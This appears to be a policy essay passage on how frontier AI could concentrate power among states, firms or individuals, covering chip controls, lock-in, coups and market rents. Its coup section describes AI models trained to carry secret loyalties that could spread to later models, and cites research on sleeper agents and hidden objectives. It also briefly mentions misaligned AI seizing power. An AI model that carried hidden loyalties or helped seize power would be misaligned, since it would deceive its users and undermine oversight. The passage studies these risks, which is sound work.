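At that strength, each improvement leads to a smaller one. If efficiency tripled, the resulting models would make research about 1.9 times as productive. This would eventually raise efficiency by another factor of 1.9, then 1.5, then 1.2, until the effect died out. Progress would continue only because companies kept adding chips and people.

Cunningham and colleagues stress that this estimate is rough, and their conclusion depends heavily on disputed inputs. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure, their formula gives a threshold of about 7% instead of 15%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues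 assume, which would raise the threshold. Outsiders cannot settle the question because AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the feedback has grown stronger recently, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even if the feedback became strong enough, it might not stay that strong. Researchers need compute for experiments, and by one estimate OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for purposes other than final training runs. AI may also improve only some parts of the process. For instance, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research could at most double its efficiency. Models could also become excellent at optimising other models without improving as quickly at militarily or economically important work.

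### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought considers whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage by outgrowing all others, without attacking anyone. At present, large and small economies can grow at the same rate, so their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI systems and robots could do all work, a country could turn its output into more labour and that labour into more output, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

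Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t), in which Y<sub>0</sub> is an economy's starting size and k sets the pace of growth. If k is 0.01 and two economies that do not trade start at sizes 2 and 1, they reach 4 and 1.3 after 25 years. After 45 years they reach 20 and 1.8, so the larger economy has gone from twice the size of the smaller one to 11 times its size. The equation makes the larger economy infinite after 50 years, so it can describe growth only for a limited period.

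Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading together. To prevent this, a leader would need more than half of world output. Britain's share of the world economy grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

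Forethought is most convinced by the objection that other countries can buy, imitate or steal technologies that the leader had to discover. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If German workers learned from an American model how to build advanced robots in German factories, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is a US-led alliance that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states. A club meant to prevent catastrophe would have much the same controls, so it could unintentionally make a permanent lead more likely.

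According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, countries without a frontier model might permanently lose the ability to compete in world markets if the more dramatic predictions about AI come true, although reality may be more complicated.

Members of a club might hesitate to try to outgrow everyone else. If 51 of 100 equally rich people formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A small member would therefore have reason to fear being left behind next, unless a shared ideology or a binding agreement held the club together.

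Sytsma's simulations are good evidence of what would happen if a lead in AI quality strongly reinforced itself, but little evidence of whether it will. He modelled two economies, one with a head start of between three months and two years in hardware and in the quality and use of AI, and ran the model 4,000 times with different settings. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the two moved back towards parity. But 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap assumed that a lead in AI quality widens itself. Sytsma drew this setting at random from a range between −0.3 and 0.5, in which every positive value means a self-widening lead, so about five eighths of all runs assumed one.

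They also suggest that followers should act early. Sytsma tested responses that began once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The strongest response slowed the leader's research and hardware investment. It prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-improving AI but in only 12% of those with it.

### Defeating nuclear deterrence

A poor country with nuclear weapons can deter a much richer one, so economic dominance alone might not let a leading state impose its will on Russia or China. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could undermine this deterrent by finding a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that stops every missile. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if the attacker had superintelligence.

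An attacker would need to destroy or intercept almost every warhead to avoid retaliation. Suppose that a rival has 200 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, leaving ten. If missile defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%. With defences that stop 99%, the chance is still about 10%. These numbers are invented. A real attacker would also have to rely on a system that nobody had ever tested in a nuclear war. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, because so many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

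### Controlling chips and enforcing rules

Control of the chip supply could make a lead harder to reverse, because a follower needs chips both to train models and to run them. In Sytsma's model, a rich leader can keep this advantage just by reinvesting. If its income were 100 times its rival's and it spent a tenth of it on hardware, it would invest as much each year as the rival produces in ten years.

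No country controls the whole supply chain for AI chips today. The United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, and either supplier could object if Washington tried to use them to dominate the world. The danger would grow if AI and robots enabled one country to build the whole supply chain at home. Sytsma estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, so even a determined country would need a lead of years, or much faster building methods.

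A dominant power would still have to keep its position. In the past, regimes have always changed. Rulers die and their successors want different things, officials and soldiers disobey, and later generations reinterpret the founding rules. In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine these causes and how artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work that people can, might prevent such change.

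A regime with AGI could store its goals digitally and repair any copying errors. For example, if each of three copies had a 1% chance of developing a particular error before the next check, keeping the majority version would reduce the chance of preserving that error to about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance would be about 0.001%. AI systems that understood the founders' intentions could apply the rules to new cases. The regime could compare these systems with stored originals to detect any drift. Loyal AI systems could also replace the police and soldiers who might otherwise rebel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such a regime could feasibly pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

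Their claim is about what would be possible, and it depends on two large conditions. Developers would have to be able to make AI systems reliably pursue a given goal, which they cannot yet do. The regime would also have to be safe from outside attack, either because it dominated the world or because the other powers had agreed to it. AI enforcement could make a dominant position last, but a state would have to reach that position by other means.

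### What could close the gap

Competitors can learn a developer's ideas even if they never obtain its model weights. According to Forethought, OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier for others to build when it announced the model with a chart showing that it did better when it used more compute to answer a question. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they receive, and engineers can take apart the chips and robots they buy.

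AI companies' leads over one another have been short-lived. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

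National leads are less fragile than company leads. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 was American, even as the lead moved between companies. Diffusion has so far kept China close, but it hasn't caught up. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. American companies share advantages that Chinese companies lack, such as access to the best chips, and engineers can move from one American company to another.

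Espionage could shorten the gap further, but its value depends on the speed of progress. If spies always delivered the leader's newest model three months late, the leader would have a model 1.7 times as capable as the stolen one if capability doubled every four months, and 8 times as capable if it doubled every month. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects cyberattacks on the leader to become much harder, and argues that leaks and spying happen at an ordinary human pace, so they would fall behind if AI sped up everything else. The argument about pace is plausible for stolen ideas, which people have to understand and apply, but less convincing for stolen weights, since a thief can run a copied model straight away.

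Physical work may slow the leader more than it slows a follower who can copy the result. A design for a better missile or medicine still has to go through testing, procurement and production. Data centres take about one to five and a half years to build, by Sytsma's figures. Six months is a long time in AI research, but it is too short for an army to re-equip itself with current methods.

A rival might also use force before the lead became decisive. Patell and Guest warn that a government could accept the risk of nuclear war if it believed American AI threatened its country's survival. The United States could promise restraint, but an aggressive government would have an incentive to make the same promise and break it once it had overwhelming power. Even a sincere government could not bind its successors. Reputation would offer little protection, because states normally punish broken promises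 in later dealings, and a dominant state might no longer need anyone's cooperation.

Uncertainty makes such a war less likely. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. If the rival gave each a one-in-three chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the combined risk would be about 4%. Few governments would start a war with a nuclear power over a risk that small. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so a frightened government might estimate a far higher risk.

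### The American atomic monopoly

The closest precedent is the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Many American officials had expected it to last much longer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

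Spies helped end the American nuclear monopoly. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and others inside the American project passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first device closely followed that design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It would have built a bomb anyway, because it had excellent physicists and put enormous resources into its own project.

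The United States also tried to control the supply of uranium. From 1944 it worked with Britain to buy up the world's high-grade ore, and Groves believed that the Soviet Union had little of its own. The Soviet Union was short of uranium at first, but it used poorer ore and opened mines in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Advanced chips are far harder to replace than uranium ore, so controls on them may last longer. Secrecy also lost the United States goodwill. In 1946 Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, the country's wartime partner, which then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

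The American nuclear monopoly brought fewer political gains than one might expect. The Soviet Union still rejected the American plan for international control, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The bomb did let the United States bring most of its soldiers home while still promising to defend Western Europe. It may also have made the Soviet Union more cautious, but historians cannot easily show what Stalin would have done without it.

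Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in 1946 that if the country were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity to make atomic weapons in any country it did not fully trust. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

President Truman never adopted such a policy, partly because the United States was too weak to carry it out. It had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. The Harmon report, a US military study from May 1949, estimated that an attack with 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. Moral objections mattered too. NSC-68, a major policy review in 1950, noted that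 many Americans would find a preventive attack repugnant, and Truman said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs shows that a monopoly can end sooner than its holder expects, and that a government with a unique weapon may decline to use it against its main rival. However, AI may speed up AI research, whereas atomic bombs did not help scientists design better bombs. American restraint also owed a good deal to the small number of bombs and the size of the Soviet army, and a state with a decisive AI advantage would not face comparable obstacles.

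The United States had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and the Soviet Union about five. By 1960 the totals were roughly 18,600 and 1,600. The American lead had grown by more than 16,000 warheads, but the Soviet Union could now do unacceptable damage in return. Whether a growing AI lead would be decisive similarly depends on whether followers can become capable enough to defend themselves while remaining far behind.

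### Which mistake leaves more room for correction

Governments deciding how widely to share frontier AI could make either of two irreversible mistakes. They could let a developer publish weights that prove dangerous, and nobody could recall the copies. Or they could let a few states gain so much power that nobody could ever take it from them.

A model's release becomes irreversible within days, after which anyone can have that model, but governments can still repair software, stockpile medicines, restrict chips and forbid the release of the next model. Power concentration takes longer to become irreversible. The United States, for example, abandoned its three-tier chip rule within months and its order against Anthropic after 18 days. But each year of restriction may make a reversal harder, and reversal may become impossible without anyone noticing. If a restriction had a 3% chance each year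 of becoming permanent, the total chance would be 14% after five years and 46% after 20.

The room for correction therefore depends largely on the worst thing a released model could help somebody do. An attack like NotPetya would be very expensive, but people could learn from it and change their policy. People living under a locked-in regime could not correct its mistakes, on AI or anything else, even if it treated them well. Open release therefore leaves more room for correction when a model's worst likely use is a disaster on the scale of NotPetya. A pandemic that killed most of humanity would leave less room than almost any regime, so the case for withholding a model that could help cause one is much stronger.

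Governments will often not know which kind of model they have. Waiting then seems safer, because a state that withholds a model can still release it later. But only the states that hold the model can decide to release it, and they may be less willing to do so once they no longer need anything from the states without it.

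## From a few states to a few people

A few ministers, officials and company executives decide whether a group of states releases or withholds a model. Restricting frontier AI to a few states may therefore also restrict control of it to a few people, who could use it against their own citizens as well as foreigners. AI could also let rulers act without the many people they have always needed to carry out their plans.

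### The power to refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. Enough lawmakers got into the chamber to hold a vote, and all 190 present voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of the soldiers and police.

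In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. But a single refusal is often not enough. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989. His superiors imprisoned him, and his army took a leading part in the crackdown under other commanders.

Suppose an illegal order needs ten commanders, each has a 20% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. If they decide independently, all ten will comply only 10.7% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). If ten copies of one AI model replace them, the copies will probably all decide alike, so the order will succeed 80% of the time even if the model is as likely to refuse as a typical commander. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't fully independent and the true difference would be smaller.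 Uniformity could also work against a ruler, because if developers had trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, every copy would refuse them, though much would then depend on who could retrain the model.

Workers and taxpayers can refuse too. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if capital can replace labour, people who live by their work lose their leverage, and far fewer people own capital. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served human interests reasonably well only because they needed human participation. Income and payroll taxes on individuals supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less to fear from a strike or a recession. People could lose this influence without anyone planning it, as each employer and ministry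 chose the cheaper option.

States that depend on oil revenue are the closest comparison. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011 after studying countries over much longer periods. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison gives some reason to worry about states with weak institutions, but less reason to expect established democracies to fail.

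Replacing soldiers would require many robots or autonomous weapons, but a government could much sooner replace the people who watch the population. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informants, together roughly one for every 59 inhabitants. AI that could read messages and track faces on camera would do much of that work, with few people needed who might leak information or hesitate.

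### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what would happen if AI surpassed the best human experts in the skills most useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so they base their case on reasoning about future systems and on how coups have worked without AI.

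A head of government could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. He might present each step as a way to save money or respond faster to an enemy. The systems would be dangerous even if they worked exactly as instructed, because their instructions would put one person's orders above the law.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Someone with enough access to a model's training could make it secretly serve him while it appeared to serve its official users. If the armed forces then adopted the model, he could gain influence over them without holding any military office. Davidson and colleagues warn that a model with such a loyalty might pass it on when it helped to build later models, so one act of sabotage could affect many systems.

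Experiments suggest that AI models can have hidden behaviours that are hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted a harmful behaviour in a language model and showed that it could survive standard safety training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams tried to find a model's secret aim. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. The planted behaviours were much simpler than a lasting political loyalty, but the exercise suggests that outsiders who can only use a model have little chance of checking whom it serves.

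A group with exclusive access to the strongest models could gain power without corrupting anyone else's systems. It could use the models to plan, find weaknesses in its opponents' computers and design weapons, while everyone who might stop it had only human advisers or older models. This could happen if one AI project moved far ahead of the others, or if a few senior people inside a project kept its best model for themselves. Anthropic already limits Mythos 5 to selected partners to prevent misuse. There is no sign that anyone has used this access to gain political power, but the same practice would be dangerous if the gap between restricted and public models became very large.

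The three mechanisms can reinforce one another. For example, a project leader with exclusive access to a very capable model could use it to make the systems he sells to the government secretly loyal to him.

In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that people who attempted a coup of this kind would also make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to carry out the coup, and they could hardly ask other people to supervise those systems.

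Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to prohibit help with coups, enforce that rule inside the project as well as for customers, and test their models for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and more than one institution to have access to the strongest models. Most of these measures need someone outside the leadership who can inspect the AI systems, or a competing system to compare them with.

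### What restriction adds

A tiered regime could remove both. It would have to protect model weights from theft, which is easier if few people have access to them. Security clearances, closed sites and limits on what staff may tell outsiders would help against spies. They would also make it harder for an employee to notice that a colleague had tampered with a model, or to warn a journalist or legislator. Governments can reduce this conflict by clearing a few outside inspectors, as they do for nuclear weapons, but the inspectors then depend for their clearance on the people they inspect.

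Foreign systems matter because people can use them to resist their own government. An opposition party that distrusted its country's official models could download a Chinese or French one to analyse documents, check a model's answers or defend its computers. If the club had banned open-weight models and stopped outsiders from building their own, the only other strong models would belong to fellow members, who might prefer not to offend a partner. (Rival members might also restrain one another, which is a separate matter.)

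These effects depend on how strict the regime is. Current US chip licences do not require secrecy or forbid Americans to publish weights, so they add little to the risk of a coup in the United States. A regime strict enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists for many years would add much more to that risk. A government could still limit these effects by restricting only models with particular dangerous skills and letting the public use good general ones.

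### An estimate of the risk

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in November 2026 under the pseudonym nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend.

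nonplus attributes more than half of this risk to routes in which a head of government takes part. In the two largest, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of a company add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. nonplus considers them less likely mainly because a company's own government could notice it becoming too powerful and would have the means to stop it.

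The numbers come from a mixture of overall gut estimates and a simple model, whose inputs are themselves gut estimates about narrower questions. They aren't based on the frequency of past events, and nonplus gives wide ranges. Breaking a question into parts can expose a weak step in the reasoning, but small errors in the parts can also multiply. A route with four steps, each with a 50% chance, has a 6% chance overall. If each step has a 60% chance, the overall chance is 13%, and few people can tell a 50% chance from a 60% one when they think about unprecedented events.

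The 23% also applies only if both assumptions hold, so it is not a forecast under present conditions. If a reader thought there was a 60% chance that both would hold, these scenarios would add only about 14% to their overall estimate (0.6 × 0.23). Other scenarios, including those in which AI escapes human control, would need their own estimates.

The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total, because it depends on a reason that others can examine. Governments have police, courts and armies, and companies do not. If the ranking is right, a policy that moves frontier AI out of private hands and into a government's would protect against the smaller danger and could increase the larger one. Supporters of export controls on China can also cite the ranking as a reason to fear an autocracy winning the race. The controls could make one of the two largest routes less likely, but they could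 make the other more likely if they led to a close partnership between the White House and one company.

### One national project or several

Some people who expect AGI soon want the United States and its allies to merge their efforts into a single project. In "Should there be just one Western AGI project?" (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, tentatively oppose the idea, mainly because they think it would concentrate power.

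A single project would have fewer sites and people to protect, and a government could give it military-grade security. It would also have no domestic competitors, so its managers could delay a model for months of testing without losing customers. But a single project would not end the race with China, and it might make it worse if Beijing saw the project as an attempt to gain a decisive advantage.

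Several projects can check one another. Engineers who dislike what their employer is doing can move to a competitor. The government can compare what different companies tell it, and can use one company's models to look for hidden loyalties in another's. No single leader controls all the strongest systems. These advantages shrink if the projects collude or one gets far ahead.

A dispute in early 2026 showed the value and the limits of this check. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse the military and stay in business, which the staff of a single government project could not have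 done. But OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. A government refused by one supplier can turn to a competitor, so having several projects protects the public only if more than one of them holds to the same limit.

The strongest disagreement is about security. Hadshar and Davidson expect the US government to be able and willing to provide or require strong protection for several projects. Critics reply that the whole would be only as secure as the weakest project, and that more projects mean more people who could leak secrets or spy. Suppose that four projects each have a 2% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year and a fifth has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one theft is then 26%. Bringing the fifth up to the standard of the others would reduce this to 9.6%, but a single project at that standard would have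 a risk of only 2%.

The critics are right about the direction of this effect, but the comparison is too favourable to a single project. Spies would concentrate on that project, and a successful theft would give them the combined work of all the best researchers. A theft from the weakest of five projects might yield a model several months behind the best, though the lag would matter little if the older model could already help somebody make a biological weapon.

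Critics also say that most capabilities spread eventually, so people without access can wait a few years, and that the real concern should be totalitarianism. Hadshar and Davidson answer that they fear the imbalance of power during the delay, rather than the delay in benefits itself, because even a short imbalance could give somebody the chance to establish a totalitarian regime. Others think the worst case is less bad than it sounds, because if AI makes goods extremely cheap, even a single ruler with a little generosity could give everyone a comfortable life. But people would then depend on the ruler staying generous, as in Pettit's example of the kind master.

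Whether to merge the projects depends heavily on how likely one thinks other catastrophes are. Suppose a power grab would be as bad as a catastrophe from misalignment or proliferation, and that merging would cut the chance of such a catastrophe by a quarter but raise the chance of a power grab from 10% to 15%. Merging would then lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points for someone who started at 8%, and by ten points for someone who started at 40%, compared with the five points it would add to the chance of a power grab. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misalignment below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many others' estimates, and they have not modelled the comparison in detail.

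### Whether democracies would check their own leaders

Supporters of a club can reply that its leading members would be democracies, whose voters, courts and legislatures already restrain leaders. South Korea is good evidence for this, as are Poland, Brazil and Hungary, where voters removed governments that had weakened democratic institutions. In the US, members of both parties in Congress demanded explanations within a week of the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

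Formal institutions seem to need help from outside, however. Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* reports that, in dictatorships and backsliding democracies since the Cold War, opponents who relied only on lawsuits, legislation and voting had about a 7.5% chance of stopping the decline, compared with around 53% where there was also broad civil resistance. Large movements may form more easily where a government is already weak, so resistance probably does not explain the whole difference. In Truthdig's account, leaders fall when businesses, unions, churches and security forces stop complying. In South Korea, too, the lawmakers could vote only because the soldiers had not cleared the building. If AI let a leader do without most of these groups, the leader would lose less when they refused to comply.

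Another difficulty is that checks and balances that developed at human speed may not work at the speed of AI, as Hadshar warns in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. The June order is already a small example, since the head of BIS answered questions in Congress only after the government had lifted the controls. A few people could also take power without anything that looks like a coup. In a scenario Hadshar describes to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Americans continue to vote and grow richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

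US law currently does little to prepare for this. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority will receive the companies' reports or be able to punish them. Congress could change that by law. It could also supervise the executive much better if it had its own access to the strongest models and experts to examine them. Hadshar also wants several branches of government to have the best systems.

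Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He would prefer some form of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he expects to take years. The article objects that nobody voted for companies to build such systems.

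The reply about democracies also does not cover every likely member. A club that could stop dangerous models from spreading would probably have to include China, where neither voters nor independent courts can remove the leadership. Chinese leaders still depend on officials, soldiers and workers, and this dependence may be the main limit on their power at home. If AI removed that limit while the club kept foreign models out, people in China would have fewer ways to resist than they do now.

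## How restriction benefits the leading firms of member states

People who lose access to foreign AI models still want to use AI, so they turn to the companies that remain. A club that kept frontier AI within a few states would therefore protect those states' AI companies from competition, even if its founders only wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

An economic rent is income above what a supplier would need to stay in business. A company can earn one for a while by making a better product, or for much longer if a rule keeps competitors out. A company may also become a national champion, a private or state firm that its government favours as the country's leader in an industry, as China favours Huawei. Regulatory capture occurs when regulators serve the industry they oversee instead of the public. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss add that the industry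 must have brought this about on purpose, so profiting from a rule is not enough to show capture.

### How a rule about states shields companies

If the United States and China agreed that nobody else could train the largest models, the French developer Mistral could not catch up with OpenAI, however good Mistral's engineers were. The agreement would not need to name any company to have this effect.

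Restriction would also make it harder for new firms in member states to compete. Member states that wanted to prevent theft would require guarded data centres, vetted staff and regular inspections. Much of this costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the burden is heavier for a small developer.

Customers outside the member states could use only approved suppliers. An Indonesian bank that had built its software around one American model would have to rewrite and retest much of it to switch to another. Its supplier could therefore raise the price by almost the cost of switching without giving the bank a reason to leave.

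Governments inside the club could also come to depend on the leading firms. Segal points out that AI companies understand their models better than regulators do. He compares about $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. If only one or two companies could supply the armed forces, a regulator who suspended one of them might disable the government's own systems. The US military already has a similar problem with weapons. In 2022 it reported that mergers since the 1990s had reduced its main aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to five.

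### A model of the gain

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published a model in 1838 that helps estimate what the remaining companies could gain. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the market sets a single price. If Q is total output, the price is:

P = a − Q

Each unit costs c to produce, and a − c = 12, so the markup over cost is 12 − Q. A firm that sells slightly more earns the markup on the extra output but lowers the price of the q units it already sells. It therefore stops expanding when the markup equals q. With n identical firms, Q = nq, which gives:

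q = 12 / (n + 1)

Each firm's profit is its output times the markup, or q<sup>2</sup>.

| Firms | Output of each | Total output | Markup | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

Excluding three of the five firms raises each remaining firm's profit from 4 to 16, a combined gain of 24. The excluded firms lose 12 in total, and customers lose 18 because some pay more and others stop buying. Each remaining firm could spend almost 12 on lobbying for the exclusion and still gain from it. The customers' loss might be spread across millions of people, leaving each with little reason to fight the exclusion.

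Expensive safety rules can have the same effect, but they benefit established companies only if they drive out enough competitors. If every firm had to pay 10 to comply, only two could cover the cost, and each would keep 6, more than the 4 it earned before. If compliance cost 8, three firms could cover it, and each would keep only 1.

The numbers are invented, and in the model, AI is a uniform product that every firm makes at the same cost. Real developers spend heavily on training, and with fewer competitors, each could spread that expense over more customers, so prices might rise less than in the model. Unless the club bans them, free open-weight AI models also limit what anyone can charge for closed ones. Collusion would raise prices further, since two firms acting as one would cut output from 8 to 6 and share a profit of 36.

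The model also leaves out the customers that a restriction stops companies from serving. If a rule removed three competitors but closed half the market, each remaining company would still earn 8, twice what it earned before. If a company lost half its market but none of its competitors, its profit would fall from 4 to 2. Companies that sell different things may therefore disagree about the same rule.

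### Cloud companies under the Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 never operated, so nobody profited from it, but it is the most detailed example of how limits on countries can benefit companies. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the basic cap would have let each second-tier country, such as Brazil or Malaysia, import the equivalent of 49,901 H100 chips up to 2027. A single cluster costing about $1 billion could have used up that allowance.

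The largest cloud companies could avoid this cap. A company from a first-tier country could apply to become a "universal validated end user", and the chips it then installed abroad would not count against any country's allowance. But BIS let such a company keep at most 25% of its AI computing power outside first-tier countries, with at most 7% in any one country outside that tier, and required US companies to keep at least half in the United States. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) found no precedent for such location limits in US export rules.

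A US company with two million chips could thus have installed 140,000 of them in Brazil, almost three times the national cap. A Brazilian competitor could have applied for a national version of the same status, but the Brazilian government would first have had to reach an agreement with Washington. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the limit for this national status at 320,000 chips over two years. As Gibson Dunn explains, BIS set this limit so that a company would stay about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

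The rule also restricted training models more tightly than using them. Approved cloud companies could sell access to finished models in second-tier countries, but they needed US permission to train the largest closed models there or to rent out computing power to local developers for that purpose. A Polish developer, for example, would have needed that permission to rent an American data centre and train a competitor to the American models that Polish banks could already use.

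To qualify, a company had to meet 19 sets of conditions. Its server rooms could have no windows, and it needed either constant guard patrols or an alarm system with a fifteen-minute response. It also had to show that it did not depend on advanced Chinese chips. Patel and colleagues expected Amazon, Google and Microsoft to qualify easily and to stay well within the location limits for years. They expected cloud companies from second-tier countries to lose out, along with the owners of half-built data centres there. Malaysia alone had about 3 gigawatts of capacity under construction, although some of it was for the Chinese customers whom BIS wanted to exclude. A few large outsiders, such as G42 in the United Arab Emirates, would probably have obtained licences.

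In return, the favoured companies would have had to report the location of their chips to the US government twice a year, give 60 days' notice before moving any between countries, and open their records to auditors. BIS could have withdrawn their status if they failed to comply. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the aim as keeping computing power under US oversight wherever companies installed it. A national champion in this position has a protected market but also helps carry out its government's policy.

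US officials wrote the rule, and four departments would have had to approve each applicant. The White House said it had spent ten months talking to companies, members of Congress and allies. Ken Glueck (2025), an executive at the cloud company Oracle, complained in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that officials had held no consultation or public comment period. Both accounts could be true if officials had spoken to some companies in private, but then outsiders could not tell whose advice the officials had taken.

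### Project Glasswing

A company can also restrict access to a powerful model without any government rule. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Fortune (2026), the company worried that the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely.

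Anthropic chose eleven launch partners, all headquartered in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members after several weeks of work with the existing partners, the security industry and the US government.

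Many people outside the programme benefited from it. When a partner fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in states that a club would exclude.

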